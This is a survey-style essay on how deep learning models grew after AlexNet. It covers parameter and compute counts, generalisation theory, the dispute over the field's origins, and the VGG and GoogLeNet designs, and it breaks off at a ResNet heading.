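# The growth of deep learning models since AlexNet, as the survey literature records it

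## How the size of a network and its generalisation are measured

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers to do tasks such as classifying images, recognising speech, and translating and writing text. Researchers proposed deep networks as early as the 1960s, but they came into wide use only in the early 2010s. The usual landmark is 2012, when the image classifier AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Since then, networks have gained more layers and more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and they use more computation and training data. Many surveys have followed this growth, but they differ in what they mean by a "larger" or "more complex" network. They also disagree about how far size explains newer networks' better performance on new data.

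### Networks, parameters and training

The basic unit of a network, the neuron, takes several numbers as input. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a non-linear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* that without the nonlinear function f, a chain of weighted sums, however long, reduces to simple linear algebra. A layer is a row of neurons that work side by side, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of neurons in each. A deep network has at least two layers between input and output. In 2017 Sze and colleagues put the typical range at five to more than a thousand layers.

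The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and nobody sets them by hand. Training usually starts from random values and computes the loss, a number that expresses how far the outputs lie from the correct answers on the training examples. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w(new) = w(old) − α · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss L changes with that weight, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute all these rates in one backward pass through the network. The procedure repeats many times, and then the parameters stay fixed. Running the finished network on an input is called inference.

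Layers differ in how often they use each weight. A fully connected layer connects every input to every output, with a separate weight for each connection. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, computes each output from a small window of the image and reuses the same few weights at every position of the window.

### Counting size

The number of parameters is the easiest measure to establish. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, note that one can usually calculate it from the architecture even when a paper omits it. But the parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to run the network. Engineers measure that in multiply-accumulates (MACs), each of which is one multiplication plus one addition.

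*Hardware for Machine Learning* (2016) breaks down the number of weights and multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) by layer type. AlexNet's fully connected layers hold 58.6 million of its 61 million weights but perform only 58.6 million of its 724 million MACs, because each weight is used once per image. The convolutional layers hold 2.3 million weights and perform 666 million MACs, so each weight is used about 290 times. Cutting back the fully connected layers and adding convolutional ones can therefore reduce a network's weights while increasing its MACs. ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, has 25.5 million weights and needs 3.9 billion MACs, according to Sze and colleagues, which is less than half of AlexNet's weights and more than five times its MACs.

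Models can rank in opposite orders when quality is judged per parameter and per floating-point operation (FLOP; a MAC amounts to two of these). *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared three versions of the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The Universal Transformer, which has few parameters for its depth because it uses the same weights in layer after layer, did well per parameter but poorly per FLOP. The Switch Transformer showed the opposite pattern. It is a mixture of experts, a network split into many blocks of which only a few process any one token (a word or part of a word). Neither parameter count nor FLOP count reliably predicts speed. Operations that must run one after another, as in a very deep network, take longer than the same number run in parallel, and fetching numbers from memory can take longer than multiplying them.

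Training compute is the total arithmetic over the whole of training. The research group Epoch AI maintains a large database of models, and the documentation page Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out the usual calculation. A forward pass costs about two FLOP per connection. The backward pass costs twice as much as the forward one, which brings the total to six per connection for each example. One then multiplies by the number of examples and by the number of times training runs through them. For Transformer language models this becomes

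C ≈ 6 × N × D

with N parameters and D training tokens, if training goes through the data once. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so C comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Records* also gives a second route, from 1.72 million hours of chip time at 40% utilisation, and this yields 7.7 × 10²³. The two agree to within a tenth, but Llama 2 is one of the best-documented models of recent years. Since N and D enter the formula on equal terms, a small model with plenty of data can cost more to train than a large one with little.

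### What a network could represent and what it has learned

None of these counts expresses how complicated a function the network computes. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, separate two ideas that the phrase "model complexity" runs together. Expressive capacity belongs to an architecture: it is how complicated a function that architecture could represent under its best choice of parameters. Effective complexity belongs to one particular network with its parameters fixed. Let H be the hypothesis space, the set of all functions that the architecture can produce, and h one function in it. Then

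capacity(H) = sup { effective complexity(h) : h ∈ H }

where the supremum, sup, is the lowest ceiling that no member of the set exceeds. Their example is the quadratic f(x) = ax² + bx + c. Its capacity is quadratic. With a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 it becomes x + 1, a straight line, and its effective complexity is only linear. The formula has three parameters either way.

Hu and colleagues identify four factors that affect a network's complexity. The framework (the type of network and its non-linear function) and the size are chosen before training and mainly set the range of possible complexity. The optimisation process and the data then determine where in that range the trained network falls. For example, an architecture trained on two classes that a straight line can separate learns a far simpler function than the same architecture trained on ImageNet.

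The maximum complexity a network can reach can be far greater than its typical complexity. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at creases, so counting the pieces measures its complexity. Hu and colleagues review a proof by Montúfar and colleagues that the maximum number of pieces rises exponentially with depth. A layer can map several regions of the input onto the same output, and every crease that later layers add then reappears in all of those regions. Hanin and Rolnick studied the average instead and found that, in randomly initialised networks with a single input, the number of pieces grew only in proportion to the number of neurons. For networks with more inputs, a related measure stayed proportional to the number of neurons during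 training, whatever the depth.

Ba and Caruana trained a shallow network to imitate the outputs of a deep one, and it reached the same accuracy, sometimes with no more parameters. A shallow network trained directly on the original labels was less accurate. Shallow networks could evidently represent the function the deep network had learned, and Ba and Caruana conjectured that depth may help partly by making training easier.

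Hu and colleagues define effective complexity as a property of one finished network, but one measure they list under it does not fit that definition. This measure, from Nakkiran and colleagues, is the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. It depends on the architecture, the procedure and the data together.

### Training error and test error

von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give a plain account of how theorists framed learning before the boom in deep networks. Examples come independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution. The training error is a function's average loss on the examples in hand. Its risk is the average loss over the whole distribution, which nobody can compute, so practitioners estimate it with the test error, the error on examples they have held back from training. The generalisation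 gap is the difference between the risk and the training error.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say that a classifier generalises well if the gap between its training error and its error on new examples is small, and they warn that a small gap does not make it accurate. A two-way classifier that errs on 40% of training examples and 40% of new ones has no gap and is nearly useless. Much of the deep learning literature instead uses "generalisation" to mean performance on new examples, and the two definitions can rank networks differently. A network with no training error and 5% test error has a wider gap than one with 10% training error and 11% test error, but it is the better classifier. Both definitions also assume that the training data and the new examples come from the same fixed distribution. If the new examples differ systematically from the training data, which is called distribution shift,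 a low error on held-back examples no longer guarantees much about performance on the new ones.

### The expectation before 2012

Suppose a statistician draws many training sets from the same source and fits a model to each. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and variance is the scatter of the predictions around that average. For squared error, the expected test error is the sum of squared bias, variance and unavoidable noise. A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias and low variance. A high-degree polynomial can pass through every point, including the measurement errors, but its shape will change a lot with the next sample. Most statisticians therefore expected test error to fall and then rise as complexity grew, and to be lowest at what von Luxburg and Schölkopf call "moderate" complexity. Complexity traditionally meant the number of free parameters,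 which *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) describes as an intuitive measure of worst-case capacity.

Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, traces the bias-variance tradeoff back to at least 1952 and finds it in seven textbooks. Geman and colleagues gave its best-known statement for neural networks in 1992: "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance."

Learning theory supplied a second argument, based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of functions shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points 0 or 1, some function in the class reproduces the labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter, and *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives the formal definition. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points in all eight ways, provided the points are not in a row, but they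 cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is three. The idea behind the measure is that when a class can fit any labels, a perfect fit to the real ones is no evidence of a pattern.

For a class with VC dimension d and a training set of m examples, one standard bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

risk ≤ training error + √[ (8d · ln(2em/d) + 8 · ln(4/δ)) / m ]

When the VC dimension d equals the number of examples m, the added term is above 3. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. Reducing the term to 0.1 requires more than 8,000 examples for each unit of VC dimension.

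*Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* points out that VC dimension is not the same as parameter count, since some model families with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension. In ReLU networks, however, VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, and also with depth, according to results that Hu and colleagues collect. AlexNet had 61 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, so this theory could not guarantee that it would generalise.

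The lack of a guarantee that a model will generalise does not prove that it will overfit. Neal argues that an upper bound on error does not show that the error is high, which would take a lower bound for realistic cases. Similarly, the classical result that the variance of linear regression grows with the number of parameters does not apply when parameters outnumber examples, because it requires a matrix that is no longer invertible in that case.

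The experimental support was uneven too. Geman and colleagues obtained clear U-shaped curves for nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, but in their neural networks the variance fell as the largest networks grew. They attributed this to convergence problems and perhaps to stopping training early, and kept their claim. *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) observes that later networks were large enough to fit their training data perfectly and still gave the best results available. Researchers went on to describe a "double descent", in which test error falls a second time beyond the point of perfect fit.

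### The kinds of survey

Most accounts of the growth are narrative reviews of architectures that go through the networks in historical order, explain each design and tabulate its size, as *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) does. These reviews show what changed and when, but they cannot isolate a cause, because successive networks differed in depth, width and training method at once. Their figures also need checking. *The History Began from AlexNet* gives LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, 431,000 weights, while the survey by Sze and colleagues gives it 60,000.

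In benchmark comparisons, researchers run the networks themselves. *Benchmark Analysis of Representative Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Bianco, Cadene and colleagues, 2018) reports measurements of more than 40 image networks on the same two machines. The measurements show that size alone does not determine accuracy, since VGG-13 has far more parameters than ResNet-18 but was almost equally accurate. The paper's conclusion that accuracy seemed to have no relationship with either parameters or operations goes too far, because the most accurate network in its own chart, NASNet-A-Large, also needed the most computation. Bianco and colleagues collected networks that others had already trained, so differences in accuracy may come from the training as much as from the architecture.

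Theory reviews such as that of Hu and colleagues gather proofs about whole classes of networks, which experiments cannot supply. But the proofs rely on assumptions, such as random weights, a single input or only two layers, that exclude most networks in practical use, and a bound may be far above a network's ordinary behaviour. Hu and colleagues judge that VC dimension offers only weak practical guidance for deep networks because it is always too high.

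Datasets of models cover many models but record little detail about each. Villalobos and colleagues used 238 models, and Epoch AI's database has 3,731, with a parameter count for 64% of them and training compute for 38%. These datasets are the best source for rates of growth, but their figures are imprecise, and Epoch AI grades its entries by whether they are accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. The selection of models is a greater limitation. Villalobos and colleagues kept only the largest model from each paper, and Epoch AI prefers the version of a model family that used the most compute, according to *Inclusion*. The datasets therefore track prominent models at their largest and omit many of the smaller versions needed to test the effect of size. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark performance, so those entries cannot be used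 as evidence that more compute improves performance.

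## AlexNet in 2012 and the dispute over where the history begins

### The ImageNet contest

AlexNet owes its reputation to a contest that used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li conceived the collection in 2006 and wanted it to cover every noun in the English language. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) recounts that her team gathered pictures from the internet, sorted them with WordNet, a database of words and their relationships, and then paid gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them. Most earlier labelled image sets held tens of thousands of pictures, while ImageNet came to hold more than 15 million in roughly 22,000 categories.

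The annual contest began in 2010 and used a subset with 1,000 categories. Entrants received about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images for choosing settings, and the organisers kept 150,000 for the test. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the five the program ranks most probable. The stricter top-1 error considers only the program's first choice. Most vision researchers then believed that people had to design the features a program looks for, such as particular arrangements of edges. According to Hsu, the best systems improved only marginally in the first two years.

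Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They described their network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which they reprinted in 2017 with a new prologue and epilogue. In the prologue, they write that the network almost halved the error rate. The reduction from the runner-up's rate was 42%.

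That winning score came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%, and averaging five similar networks reduced it to 16.4%. The other two had an extra convolutional layer and trained on the whole ImageNet collection, about 15 million images, before training on the contest data. A single network trained only on the contest's images would therefore have led the runner-up by 8 percentage points instead of 11. That is still a large lead, since the runner-up also averaged several classifiers.

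On the 2010 version of the test, the only one with public labels, Krizhevsky and colleagues report a top-1 error of 37.5% and a top-5 error of 17.0%. The best previously published results were 45.7% and 25.7%. The abstract on the conference proceedings' website (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) gives somewhat higher error rates, 39.7% and 18.9%, and a count of 500,000 neurons instead of the paper's 650,000. Anyone comparing AlexNet's numbers across surveys needs to know which version each survey copied and whether the figure is for one network or seven.

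### How the network worked

AlexNet has eight layers with weights, five convolutional and three fully connected. The first convolutional layer has 96 kernels, which are small grids of weights. Each kernel covers an 11 × 11 pixel window and has separate weights for red, green and blue, for a total of 363 weights plus one bias. The network applies each kernel at positions four pixels apart, producing a 55 × 55 map of numbers that are high wherever the image resembles the kernel's pattern.

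The 96 maps together contain 290,400 outputs. If every output had its own 363 weights and a bias, this one layer would need 105.7 million parameters. Because all positions in a map share the same weights and bias, it needs 34,944. The reduction depends on two assumptions about images: that a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting in another, and that pixels depend mostly on their neighbours. Krizhevsky and colleagues call them "strong and mostly correct". They expected a convolutional network to be easier to train than a network without these restrictions, with only slightly worse performance at best.

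Max pooling follows the first, second and fifth convolutional layers and keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 patch of a map. The patches start two positions apart, so they overlap. The first pooling step shrinks each map from 55 × 55 to 27 × 27. A function called softmax turns the last layer's 1,000 outputs into probabilities that add up to one.

AlexNet used the ReLU mainly to speed up training. Earlier networks usually used an S-shaped function such as tanh, whose slope is close to zero for large positive and negative inputs, so gradient descent hardly changes the weights there. The slope of a ReLU is one for every positive input. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared the two in a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset of tiny images. The network reached 25% training error six times faster with ReLUs. They wrote that they could not have experimented with networks as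 large as AlexNet using the older functions.

Training AlexNet took five to six days and about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images. It ran on two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer graphics cards (GPUs) with 3 GB of memory each. The network did not fit on one card, so each card held half of every layer's kernels, and the cards exchanged data only at certain layers. At 724 million multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) per image and six FLOP per MAC, counting the backward pass, the run comes to about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training the largest Llama 2 model took about 1.8 million times as much computation.

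This covers only one run of one network. Hsu reports that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in a bedroom at his parents' house. The total computation was therefore many times larger, but nobody has published a figure for it.

### Where the parameters were

A convolutional layer's parameter count is the number of kernels times the number of weights in each, plus one bias per kernel. Fully connected layers have one bias per neuron.

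| Layer | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---:|
| Convolutional 1 | 96 × (11 × 11 × 3 + 1) | 34,944 |
| Convolutional 2 | 256 × (5 × 5 × 48 + 1) | 307,456 |
| Convolutional 3 | 384 × (3 × 3 × 256 + 1) | 885,120 |
| Convolutional 4 | 384 × (3 × 3 × 192 + 1) | 663,936 |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 × (3 × 3 × 192 + 1) | 442,624 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 × (6 × 6 × 256 + 1) | 37,752,832 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 × (4,096 + 1) | 16,781,312 |
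| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 × (4,096 + 1) | 4,097,000 |
| Total | | 60,965,224 |

The 48 in the second row comes from splitting the network across two cards. The first layer produces 96 maps, but each second-layer kernel receives only the 48 on its own card. Likewise, kernels in the fourth and fifth layers receive 192 maps instead of 384. Ignoring the split raises the count of convolutional parameters from 2.33 million to 3.75 million and gives a total of 62.4 million for the whole network. The paper also gives the input width as 224 pixels, but 55 window positions at steps of four require 227 pixels if the edges aren't padded. This discrepancy doesn't affect the parameter count, because a kernel uses the same weights at every position.

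AlexNet's last three layers, which are fully connected, hold 58.6 million parameters. That is 96% of the total, and the first of the three alone holds 62%. The headline figure of 60 million therefore mostly reflects layers that do little of the network's computation.

Two of the paper's experiments bear on whether AlexNet's accuracy came from its parameters. In the first, Krizhevsky and colleagues removed single convolutional layers, and removing any of the middle ones raised the top-1 error by about two percentage points. They state that no convolutional layer holds more than 1% of the parameters. By the count above, the third holds 1.5% and the fourth 1.1%, but even these shares are unlikely to account for the drop in accuracy. Krizhevsky and colleagues concluded that depth "really is important" for the result. However, the third layer also does about 150 million of the network's 724 million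 MACs, a fifth of the total. The paper reports no shallower network widened to use the same amount of computation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from that of computation.

The other experiment compared AlexNet with a narrower version that fits on one graphics card. The narrower version had half as many kernels in every convolutional layer except the last, and its fully connected layers were the same size, so the two networks had roughly equal numbers of parameters. AlexNet's top-1 error was lower by 1.7 percentage points and its top-5 error by 1.2. Here accuracy rose with the width and computation of the convolutional layers, while the parameter count hardly changed.

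### The measures against overfitting

Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their network to overfit and gave a rough calculation to show why. Picking one label out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, so the labels of 1.2 million images supply some 12 million bits, or one bit for every five parameters. They judged this too little to learn so many parameters "without considerable overfitting" and named data augmentation and dropout as their two main remedies.

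Data augmentation means altering the training images in ways that leave the correct label unchanged. The researchers scaled every image to 256 × 256 pixels and trained the network on random 224 × 224 patches and their mirror images. This multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048, although most of them were nearly identical. The researchers also shifted the colours along the directions in which colours vary most across ImageNet, much as a change in lighting would. The colour shifts cut the top-1 error by more than one percentage point. At test time, the network averaged its predictions over ten patches of each image, which reduced the top-1 error on the 2010 test from 39.0% to 37.5%.

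For each training example, dropout gives every neuron in the first two fully connected layers a 50% chance of having its output set to zero. Each example therefore trains a different, thinned-out version of the network, though all versions share the same weights. Because any neuron may be dropped, the others have to be useful in many combinations. After training, every neuron in these layers is active but its output is halved, which roughly averages the predictions of the thinned versions. The two layers hold 89% of AlexNet's parameters. Dropout about doubled the number of training steps needed.

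Other parts of the design may also have reduced overfitting. Weight sharing keeps the number of weights in the convolutional layers small. The authors observed that overlapping the patches in max pooling made the network slightly harder to overfit. Scaling down a neuron's output when neighbouring kernels responded strongly at the same place cut the top-1 error by 1.4 percentage points. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, is a standard defence against overfitting, but here it also lowered the training error.

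The paper does not establish how much each remedy reduced overfitting. Krizhevsky and colleagues report "substantial overfitting" when either the random patches or dropout was left out, but they give no error rates for either case. They also do not report results for a smaller network with the same remedies.

### Rival starting points

*The History Began from AlexNet* gives three different starting dates. Alom and colleagues write in the abstract that the history of deep learning began in 2012, and in the introduction that the field developed "largely from 2006 onward". Their timeline begins in 1943, with the first mathematical model of a neuron. Each date marks a real event, so much of the dispute is about which kind of event should count as a beginning.

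The case for 2006 rests on a training method called unsupervised pre-training. A network first learns, one layer at a time, to encode patterns in unlabelled data, and backpropagation then adjusts all the layers together using labelled examples. Hinton's group showed in 2006 that this made deep networks easier to train, and Schmidhuber (2014) notes in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* that the phrase "deep learning" came into use around then. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, in their 2015 review in *Nature*, also date the revival of interest in deep networks to around 2006. In their account, computer vision researchers largely ignored convolutional networks until the 2012 contest, then took them up.

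AlexNet used no unsupervised pre-training, although Krizhevsky and colleagues expected that it would help. The 2012 result therefore drew less on the 2006 method than a timeline linking the two suggests. Krizhevsky and colleagues instead trace AlexNet to the multilayer networks of the 1980s in their 2017 prologue. They argue that those networks had disappointed because deep networks needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation" than anyone then had.

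Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Switzerland built rival networks, puts the origins much earlier. His survey dates networks with several non-linear layers to 1965. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron, which had convolution and shared weights, followed in 1979. Researchers developed backpropagation in the 1960s and 1970s and first applied it to neural networks in 1981. LeCun and colleagues used it to train a convolutional network in 1989. By then, deep networks had proved hard to train. The commentator akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, credits Sepp Hochreiter's thesis of June 1991 with analysing the reason, which is called the vanishing gradient. The signal used to adjust each weight can shrink towards zero as it passes back through many layers.

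Researchers also trained neural networks on graphics cards (GPUs) before 2012. Until 2007, programmers had to express a calculation as a set of drawing operations to run it on a GPU, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), a paper from Schmidhuber's laboratory. Raschka, in *Machine Learning FAQ*, traces the training of convolutional networks on GPUs back to Chellapilla and colleagues in 2006, and adds that these early programs were less flexible than later ones. The 2010 paper reports a record error of 0.35% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using an ordinary deep network with neither convolution nor pre-training. Its GPU program ran up to 50 times faster than the usual versions. Schmidhuber concluded that better use of hardware seemed to matter more than better algorithms.

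The nearest precursor of AlexNet is DanNet, a deep convolutional network with max pooling, named after Dan Cireşan and trained by backpropagation on GPUs. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reported the best published results of 2011 on three image benchmarks, including an error rate of 19.51% on CIFAR-10. In August 2011, an ensemble of such networks won a traffic sign recognition contest with an error rate of 0.56%, about half that of human test subjects.

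Schmidhuber's later blog post *2011* (2021) counts four contest victories for DanNet before AlexNet's, two in 2011 and two in 2012. Hsu places all four in 2011, which conflicts with Schmidhuber's list because the contest on detecting cancer in microscope images took place in September 2012. Schmidhuber calls DanNet the first "pure" deep convolutional network to win computer vision contests. The word "pure" matters because, according to his 2014 survey, a system that combined a convolutional network with other methods had won three video competitions in 2009.

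How much AlexNet took from DanNet is harder to establish. Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) claims that groups at Toronto, Stanford and Google adopted his laboratory's networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite Cireşan's work and call their two-GPU layout "somewhat similar" to it. But Hsu reports that Krizhevsky had written his own GPU program for convolutional networks and trained it on CIFAR-10 before Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet. The citation shows that the Toronto group knew of the Swiss work, but it does not show whether they built on the Swiss program.

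Schmidhuber also objects that the AlexNet paper used ReLUs without citing Fukushima, who had introduced them in 1969. He makes a similar complaint about dropout, which he regards as a variant of a method that Stephen Hanson published in 1990. He considers neither technique necessary for winning vision contests. DanNet's victories support this view for the contests it entered, but they are weak evidence about ImageNet, where Krizhevsky and colleagues found substantial overfitting without dropout. The 2017 reprint partly addresses the complaint about citations by citing Fukushima's 1980 paper on the Neocognitron, as well as Seppo Linnainmaa and Paul Werbos, who worked on backpropagation in the 1970s.

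After Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, Durham University's *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI* (2024) argued that Fukushima and Shun'ichi Amari deserved more recognition. In 1967 Amari proposed a way for networks to adjust themselves through repeated examples, which anticipated backpropagation. In 1972 he published a learning algorithm mathematically equivalent to the one in Hopfield's celebrated 1982 paper. The article accepted that the North American researchers reached their results independently.

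*Neurons spike back*, a sociological study by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), uses citations to compare the influence over time of 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. In their account, the symbolic school mocked and excluded neural networks after the mid-twentieth-century cybernetics era, and deep learning revived that era's adaptive machines once researchers had massive data and far more computing power. Citation counts can show when an approach rose and fell, but not who had an idea first.

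Hsu, a historian and sociologist at the Computer History Museum in California, gives the most direct account of how the Toronto project came about. The museum published the original AlexNet code in March 2025, after five years of negotiation with Google, which had bought the three researchers' company. Hinton described the division of labour to the museum: "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work". Hsu's article is not neutral in the dispute, since Hinton reviewed the text and Krizhevsky supplied clarifications. Schmidhuber is not neutral either, and concedes in his 2014 survey that familiarity with his own group's work had surely biased the survey.

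### What was new in 2012

Little in AlexNet's basic design was new. Earlier networks had already used convolution, weight sharing, max pooling, backpropagation, GPU training, ReLUs and altered training images. The Toronto group introduced dropout under that name in 2012.

AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, was not the largest network of its time either. Also in 2012, Le and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. Schmidhuber reports that it learned from unlabelled images, and that a simple classifier trained on its outputs set a record on a version of ImageNet with 20,000 classes. A history of growth that treats AlexNet as the largest network of 2012 therefore starts from too low a parameter count.

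AlexNet's contribution was to train a deep convolutional network directly on more than a million labelled photographs and clearly win a test that the vision community already followed. DanNet's traffic sign images had measured 48 × 48 pixels, while ImageNet pictures at 256 × 256 have 28 times as many pixels. According to Hsu, DanNet had not changed the field because its successes were on smaller datasets. He writes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards.

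The two sides disagree more about who deserves credit than about what caused the change. Schmidhuber argued in 2014 that GPU-trained convolutional networks were a breakthrough in efficient coding, not in science. In their 2017 epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues gave much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks and called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". Both accounts attribute the change to greater resources for training known methods, though Schmidhuber stresses computation and Krizhevsky and colleagues stress data. The 2012 paper reports no run of the same network on a fraction of the images, so its experiments can't show how much each contributed.

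Krizhevsky and colleagues predicted in 2012 that their results would improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. By 2015 the error on ImageNet had fallen by a further factor of three. In 2017 they attributed that fall to better hardware, but also to more layers and "a host of technical advances".

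## Deeper image networks, often with fewer parameters, 2013 to 2019

The leading entries in the 2013 ImageNet contest still closely resembled AlexNet. They differed mainly in the first layer, which used a window of 7 × 7 pixels instead of 11 × 11 and moved it two pixels at a time instead of four. The winner, Clarifai, had a top-5 error of 11.7% without outside data, compared with AlexNet's 16.4%. From 2014 designers made networks much deeper, and by 2016 ImageNet networks had more than 200 layers. Parameter counts did not follow a similar trend. Two of the best networks of 2014 had about 140 million and 7 million parameters.

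### VGG: depth from small filters

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, tested the effect of depth by training networks with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers while keeping the rest of the design fixed. The networks are called VGG, after the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford.

The VGG networks use 3 × 3 windows in almost all their convolutional layers. Two such layers in a row, with no pooling between them, cover a 5 × 5 area of the input. If each layer takes in and puts out C channels (a channel is one map of numbers), a 3 × 3 layer has 9C² weights, so two have 18C², while a single 5 × 5 layer has 25C². Three 3 × 3 layers cover a 7 × 7 area with 27C² weights instead of 49C². The stack also applies a ReLU after every layer, so it can compute a more complicated function of the same area.

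Simonyan and Zisserman replaced each pair of 3 × 3 layers in the 13-layer network with one 5 × 5 layer, and the top-1 error rose by 7%. If the numbers of channels stayed the same, the shallower network had about 15% more convolutional weights but used about 17% fewer multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). A shortage of weights therefore cannot explain its higher error, although the reduced computation may have contributed.

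When Simonyan and Zisserman trained and tested at one image size, going from 11 to 13 to 16 layers lowered the top-5 error from 10.4% to 9.9% to 8.8%. The 19-layer network scored 9.0%. With training images of varying sizes, the 16- and 19-layer networks reached 8.1% and 8.0%. They concluded that the error had levelled off at 19 layers, but thought that deeper networks might still help on larger datasets. A 16-layer version in which three of the layers used 1 × 1 windows had an error of 9.4%, so part of the benefit of the added layers came from using windows that cover neighbouring pixels.

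VGG's parameter count barely changed across these experiments, from 133 million with 11 layers to 144 million with 19. As in AlexNet, most of the parameters are in the fully connected layers. Every version of VGG ends in the same three, which hold 123.6 million parameters. The first connects 7 × 7 × 512 outputs to 4,096 neurons and accounts for 102.8 million.

### GoogLeNet: 1 × 1 convolutions and average pooling

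VGG came second to GoogLeNet in the 2014 classification contest. *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, by Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), describes GoogLeNet, which they designed to run with no more than about 1.5 billion MACs. They saw two drawbacks in simply enlarging a network: more parameters make overfitting more likely, and increasing the number of filters in two successive layers by the same factor raises the computation by the square of that factor.

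GoogLeNet consists mainly of nine Inception modules. Each module applies 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 convolutions and a pooling step in parallel to the same input, then stacks the resulting maps. To limit computation, the module reduces the number of channels before the 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 convolutions. It does this with a 1 × 1 convolution, which computes weighted sums across the channels at each position.

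In GoogLeNet's first module, the 5 × 5 branch receives 192 channels and outputs 32. A direct 5 × 5 convolution would need 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. GoogLeNet instead reduces the 192 channels to 16, which takes 3,072 weights, and applies the 5 × 5 filters to those 16, which takes 12,800. The total is 15,872, about a tenth of what the direct convolution would need. The drawback is that everything the 5 × 5 filters receive has to fit into 16 channels.

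The other large reduction in parameters comes at the end of the network, where global average pooling replaces each 7 × 7 map with its mean. This leaves 1,024 numbers, which a single layer of about a million weights turns into scores for the 1,000 classes. A fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons on the unpooled maps, as in VGG, would have needed 205 million weights. Switching to average pooling also raised top-1 accuracy by about 0.6%, though dropout remained essential.

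GoogLeNet has about 7 million parameters, roughly a ninth as many as AlexNet, according to the layer-by-layer counts of Szegedy and colleagues. They also write that it has 12 times fewer, which would mean 5 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* still repeated the factor of 12 in October 2026. It also lists batch normalisation, a later technique, among GoogLeNet's components. The 2014 GoogLeNet paper instead describes two auxiliary classifiers, which were attached partway up the network during training to strengthen the signal reaching the early layers and removed afterwards.

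The depth usually given for GoogLeNet, 22 layers, is the length of the longest path through the network. Sze and colleagues break it down into three convolutional layers, nine modules that are each two layers deep, and one fully connected layer. The network has 57 convolutions if each is counted separately.

Szegedy and colleagues presented their result as evidence that most of the recent progress came from new ideas and better architectures, not just from bigger models, more data and faster hardware. They were more cautious about their own design, writing that it was "still questionable" whether its quality came from the theory of sparse networks that had guided them. They had also changed how they sampled training images in the months before the contest, and could not say which changes had helped.

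The contest scores also depended heavily on how the networks were tested. A single GoogLeNet had a top-5 error of 10.07% when tested on one crop (a patch cut from the test image). Averaging over 144 crops reduced this to 7.89%, and averaging seven networks over 144 crops each gave the winning 6.67%, with 1,008 times the computation of one network on one crop. Simonyan and Zisserman reported 7.0% for their best single VGG network, which was better than the best single-GoogLeNet result of 7.89%.

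### ResNet: the degradation problem and the shortcut

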